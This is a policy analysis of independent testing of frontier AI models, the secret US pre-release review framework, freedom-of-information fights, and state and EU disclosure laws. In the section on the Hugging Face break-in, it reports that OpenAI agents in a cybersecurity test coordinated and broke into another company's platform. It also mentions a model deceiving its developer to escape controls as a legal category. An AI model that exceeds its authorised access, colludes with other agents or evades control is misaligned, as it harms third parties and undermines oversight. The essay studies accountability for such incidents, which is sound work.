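**A legal right of access** would do the most to make testers independent of the companies. If a law required developers of frontier models to provide a helpful-only version a set number of weeks before release, a tester could publish a harsh result without fearing that it would lose access to the next model. But in 2025 the testers also relied on weekly meetings with the companies and quick answers to their questions. Such cooperation is harder to require by law than access to a model, so some of it might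 disappear.

Such a right would also apply only in the country that granted it. Britain could make testing by UK AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if the US government then told the company not to comply, the company would have to defy one of the two governments or give up its British customers, and it would very likely choose the latter.

Secure funding would mainly help CAISI with expertise. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year, including salary and overheads, its $10 million would pay for 20 specialists and leave nothing for computing. A budget fixed for five years would let CAISI hire more people and make it harder for a president or Congress to punish it for an unwelcome finding, though a president could still replace the director.

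The money for government testing could come from a levy on AI developers. American drug companies pay fees towards the review of their medicines, and critics say this gives the industry too much influence over the reviewers. A levy set by law would still be safer than voluntary gifts, because no company could withhold its share after a bad test result.

**Limits on moving between tester and company** would reduce the risk that testers go easy on a company they hope to join. American law restricts former senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but it generally doesn't stop them from joining a company whose work they oversaw. A one-year ban on joining any company whose model a person had tested would go further, but it would shut testers out of most of the employers who want their skills, and many good candidates wouldn't apply. Strict rules for the few people who sign off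 on results, with lighter ones for everyone else, would be more useful. Nobody should test a former employer's model while still holding shares in that company.

**More than one tester** would help when a single tester makes a mistake or comes under political pressure. Suppose each of two testers has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is

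0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%

Testers who share methods and train together will tend to miss the same things. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss the flaw is

0.09 + 0.21ρ

If two testers each miss 30% of dangerous capabilities, both will miss the same one 9% of the time if their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5 this rises to about 20%, and with a correlation of 1 the second tester adds nothing. CAISI and UK AISI often work together, which improves each agency's work but makes them less useful as a check on each other. A third tester with different methods, such as METR, might add more than a larger budget for either agency.

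Companies would also have to accept every tester's result, since otherwise they could choose the most lenient. Each additional copy of an unprotected model is another that someone could steal or lose control of.

None of these four remedies does much about political direction or the state's interest as a customer. To address these problems, Congress could give CAISI's director a fixed term and the right to publish findings without the commerce secretary's approval, and keep officials who buy models out of CAISI's decisions. Britain could do the same for UK AISI. It would also need a written commitment from Washington that American companies may share their models, because Washington could withdraw the permission reported in October as easily as it gave it.

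## What the public can check

Independent testing would do little to reassure the public if nobody outside the government knew what rules the testers followed or what officials did with the results. The US government has had written rules for reviewing frontier models before release since August 2026 but has refused to publish them.

### Accountability and transparency

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. For example, a Senate committee is a forum when it makes the commerce secretary explain why he shut down a model. If his reasons are poor, Congress can take away the power he used. Accountability is public when the forum acts on the public's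 behalf.

Transparency only means that people can see information. It helps a forum do its work, but Bovens doesn't count it as accountability, because there may be no forum that examines the information. A developer could publish a system card admitting serious weaknesses and carry on as before.

Accountability can also exist without transparency. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can question the NSA's director behind closed doors about a classified threshold, and Congress can then cut the agency's budget. But the public has to trust the committees, which rely heavily on the agency they are questioning. The committees also can't ask a virologist without clearance to judge the questions in a secret biology benchmark.

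Bovens also discusses the "problem of many hands": when many people contribute to a decision, each can plausibly blame someone else. A decision about one frontier model may involve its developer, CAISI, the NSA, the Commerce Department and several White House offices. CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to one of those offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If nobody then acted on a worrying test result, it would be harder to find out who had decided to ignore it.

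### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 directed officials to write a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to covered frontier models. On August 3, 2026, a White House official announced that the framework was finished. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to see it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But the official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

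Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework before officials went through the final version with staff from those three companies and others, including Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will get the details. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

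People briefed on the meeting described some of the framework's contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model has to be closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the government's 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several agencies share the review, which makes it even harder to identify who is responsible for the outcome.

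Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. That lets testers examine something close to the finished product, but it leaves less time to fix what they find.

The framework exempts open-weight models, although Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials are considering adding them. The exemption matters because a review before release would be the government's only chance to prevent harm from such a model. But a review could also burden small developers and do nothing about open-weight models from China. Outsiders can't tell which reasons persuaded the government to exempt these models.

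CBS News found the framework still unpublished on September 10. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had filed its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1 to get the framework. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found them almost entirely blacked out.

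On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything more, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government withheld 30 records, totalling 60 pages. It had to provide an index describing them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

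| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early | 46 | June 25 to September 17 |

Officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework, and were still approving them in mid-September. Protect Democracy had also asked for the legal authority behind the framework and Gold Eagle. The government pointed to the May draft, which predates the framework, Gold Eagle and the order that President Trump eventually signed. The index lists no terms for joining Gold Eagle.

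By early December the government still didn't seem to have released the framework. The public doesn't know who the trusted partners are, whether any foreign government can be one, or how often officials have asked a company to delay or change a model.

### Testing the case for secrecy

According to Mitchell, officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still changing. In October the government also cited the confidentiality of advice to the president and of companies' commercial information. How good these reasons are depends on which information the government is protecting.

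The case for secrecy is strongest for details of threats. If the government published which groups had tried to make a pathogen and where they had failed, the information would help the next group and might expose an informant. Outsiders could reasonably ask only that a committee with security clearance see this material.

Benchmark questions also need protection. Developers could train models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless, and an attacker might learn something from some of the biology questions. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, criticised the secrecy but told Mitchell there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark. The government could still describe the skills it tests.

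Thresholds are harder to publish safely, because a developer might train its model to stay just below a published score, and an attacker could look for the most capable model that had escaped review. But a threshold described in words reveals much less. UK AISI has already published that Mythos Preview could take over a small simulated company network. If the US threshold were "can take over such a network without help", attackers would learn almost nothing from reading it. Anthropic publishes its biological thresholds as written descriptions of this kind.

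Hiding procedures is much harder to justify. A hacker gains nothing from knowing which official makes the decision, what evidence a company must provide or how it can object. Chilson said there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The arrangements for storing unreleased models are an exception, because a thief could use them. It matters little that the framework may change, since agencies amend published rules all the time and the government could date each version.

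Secrecy about procedures also affects competition. Theresa Payton, White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody really understands what would put a model "in the penalty box". OpenAI can ask officials it already meets regularly, but a smaller developer may not know whether to allow for a 30-day review when planning a release.

Naming trusted partners would show a thief whose accounts to attack, and companies have a fair claim to keep their customer lists confidential. But Anthropic named the eleven outside launch partners of Project Glasswing, which suggests that naming large technology companies isn't very dangerous. A regional water supplier needs more protection. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would give a thief little help, and the public could judge from them, better than from the names, whether the choice was fair.

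Publishing the number of refusals would not obviously help an attacker. Officials can't formally refuse a release under a voluntary framework, so a useful count would include every request to delay, restrict or change a model. If companies never turned down such a request, that would be further evidence that the system is voluntary in name only.

### Who could demand an explanation

Congress has the broadest powers to investigate. A committee majority can subpoena documents and question officials, in secret if necessary. So far most of the pressure has come from individual members, whose letters officials can ignore. Democrats were still pressing the White House for answers on October 6 (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

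Some Republicans also want more openness. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that White House officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the executive order. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that published findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026). CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so the pause either ended quickly or didn't cover foreign models.

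Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. A subpoena would probably do more to get the framework to Congress than another year of letters. But a committee run by the president's opponents may be more interested in embarrassing him than in whether the tests are any good, and one run by his allies may not investigate at all. The White House could also fight a subpoena in court for months.

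Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside their own departments. They can obtain records, and many of their staff have security clearances. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the NSA each have an inspector general, but the White House offices that handled the framework don't. An inspector general can recommend changes but can't order them. The president can remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the notice the law requires.

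The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. It could check how long CAISI's tests last, or how many of Gold Eagle's reports lead to repairs. It has less power over the White House and the intelligence agencies. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney refused to tell the GAO which energy companies had met his energy policy task force. The GAO sued, but a judge dismissed the case in 2002 and the GAO didn't appeal. Officials could use similar arguments to resist an audit of their meetings with AI companies.

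Courts can order the government to stop, but only after someone with a legal stake brings a case. Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in a statute. That safeguard did little for Anthropic's customers in June, because Commerce relied on an export statute and then lifted the controls before any court ruled. Secrecy makes such cases harder to bring because, as Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) puts it, courts "cannot review action they cannot identify".

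People can also sue the companies. In November, four non-profits asked a court to make five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, freeze frontier development, according to Nagle (2026) in *Just the Docs*. A judge may well hesitate to order such a sweeping freeze. A narrower claim over a particular harm would have a better chance of making a company explain itself.

Freedom of information law doesn't require the person asking to have suffered any harm. Its main weakness is delay. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete even simple requests, longer than five consecutive 30-day reviews under the framework. During the 84 days Protect Democracy waited for its refusal, OpenAI and Anthropic released several frontier models.

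The government's grounds for that refusal look uneven:

- The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. In August a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, so either the official was wrong or someone classified at least part of it later.
- The government also cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Its exemption protects what companies share with the government, which doesn't obviously include rules that the government wrote itself.
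- The commercial exemption is more convincing. The government says it drew the partner lists from companies' confidential customer lists.
- The exemption for internal advice normally protects discussion before a decision. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told Mitchell that final decisions like this one are "textbook public records".

The government may have a better argument under the last exemption, because the privilege for communications with the president can cover final documents too. But it would have to explain why a privileged document could go to Google and OpenAI. A judge can read the seven pages in private and order the government to release any part it can't justify withholding. Even if the government has properly classified some passages, it seems unlikely that every sentence needs protection.

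The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires many outside groups that advise the government to announce their meetings and open their records. Officials can usually avoid these requirements by asking each company for its own opinion, as they may have done with the draft framework. They can also let companies attend meetings without giving them a vote. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, and Judicial Watch, a conservative legal watchdog, sued under the Act for records of Cheney's task force. They lost in 2005 because the court found no evidence that outsiders had a vote or a veto. An official industry council advising the Super Intelligence Force might be covered, but the director of national intelligence, who chairs the force, can exempt his own office's advisory committees for national security reasons.

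### Laws that don't depend on the partnership

State and European laws require AI companies to disclose some information whether or not they cooperate with the US government. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the newest state laws.

| Law | Starts | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
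| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents |

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can go to court to seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. The companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 faced no such penalty for breaking them. The law covers cyberattacks and also biological weapons, which the NSA's threshold leaves out.

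The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can't violate commitments they haven't made. For example, xAI's softened promise about notifying the police is much harder to violate than the original. The penalty is small relative to revenue, too. New York's law, which also allows up to $1 million for a first violation, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the smallest of them takes in $1 million in less than a day.

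Much of what companies report to California will stay confidential. A developer can remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from its published documents, but it must describe in general terms what it removed and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of them.

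The public could learn from Illinois's audits whether a developer did what it promised in its framework. A good auditor might find that a developer had skipped a biological test before releasing a model. But the developer will presumably pay the auditor, as companies pay their financial auditors, and may prefer one that is easy to satisfy. An annual audit will also often describe models that the developer has already replaced. Even so, an audit would be a considerable improvement on having a developer judge its own compliance.

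The EU has the strongest powers. Its toughest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. CAISI and UK AISI have no comparable right of access. The Commission must protect trade secrets, however, so Europeans may learn little about what it finds. A developer can also avoid the rules by not selling a model in Europe.

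None of these laws makes the US government explain its decisions. California can penalise Anthropic for breaking its safety framework, but it can't make the NSA explain why a model crossed the classified threshold. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating similar federal duties, the public would also know less about the companies.

### Two inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, published their own analysis the same day. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, they used about 1,300 transcripts to show that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack.

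METR's investigation is a partial example of accountability because METR could ask questions and reach its own judgment. But it investigated because OpenAI had invited it, and OpenAI could have refused. METR also couldn't make managers testify or punish anyone. According to its title, the investigation covered the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration", which leaves open whether people at OpenAI had been careless.

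California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). A court can order OpenAI to hand over internal messages and can question its managers under oath. If California wins, the court can also impose consequences.

The lawsuit may take years, and a settlement could end it without any finding about what went wrong. METR and Redwood gave the public a detailed account within about six weeks, soon enough for other developers to use it to make their own tests safer. The lawsuit could also make companies less candid, because a lawyer who has seen a client sued after publishing a frank report will advise other clients to publish less.

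Aviation offers a way to reduce this conflict. American investigators publish reports on the causes of air crashes, but people suing for damages can't use those reports as evidence and have to prove their case from other material. A similar rule for AI incidents would let investigators explain a failure quickly without deciding who should pay for it.

Protect Democracy presents the August reports as an example of the prompt disclosure that AI safety needs. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, argues that voluntary reports have "proven insufficient" and wants mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate. Both seem right, because the public learned a great deal from the reports, but nothing guarantees that the next company will invite METR in.

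California's SB 53 might not treat a model's break-in during a hacking test as a critical incident if it harmed only computer systems. Under the law, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. California could close this gap by adding serious unauthorised access to other people's computers to the law's list of critical incidents.

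### What the government could publish safely

The US government could publish most of the following without new legislation, although several items would need the companies' agreement.

1. **The framework itself**, without the passages on how the government stores unreleased models. Officials object that the text is still changing, but dated versions would deal with that.

2. The statute that officials rely on for the framework and for Gold Eagle. Government lawyers give better advice when they can be frank in private, so there is a case for withholding their full opinion. Officials could name the statute without releasing it.

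3. A short record of each government test, giving the model's version, the dates, the kind of access, which safeguards were on, and whether the developer fixed what the testers found. Publishing this too early could show attackers where to look. Officials could wait until the developer had fixed the problem, with a limit of perhaps 90 days for cyber flaws. Companies might also share less if they expected publicity, which is a real cost while testing remains voluntary.

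4. The criteria for choosing trusted partners and the number in each industry. The government could add the names of large partners after a model's public release, when their accounts would be less attractive to a thief. It could leave out small utilities and any customer whose contract is a genuine commercial secret.

5. Yearly totals of the models submitted, the requests to delay or change them, and the requests that companies turned down. Because so few developers take part, readers might guess which company a figure referred to. That could hurt its share price, but it wouldn't help anyone attack a computer or make a weapon.

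6. Gold Eagle's figures for flaws received, confirmed and repaired, with the typical time each repair took. A large backlog might encourage attackers, but Anthropic published similar totals for Glasswing, and attackers already know that maintainers are behind.

7. For biology, the length of each test, the qualifications of those who judged it, and whether the developer strengthened its safeguards afterwards. This needs the most caution, because even a bare statement that a model had failed would tell an attacker which one to use. The government should give such a result to a cleared committee at once and publish only after the developer has fixed the problem. If the model is open-weight and already public, there may be no safe time to publish it.
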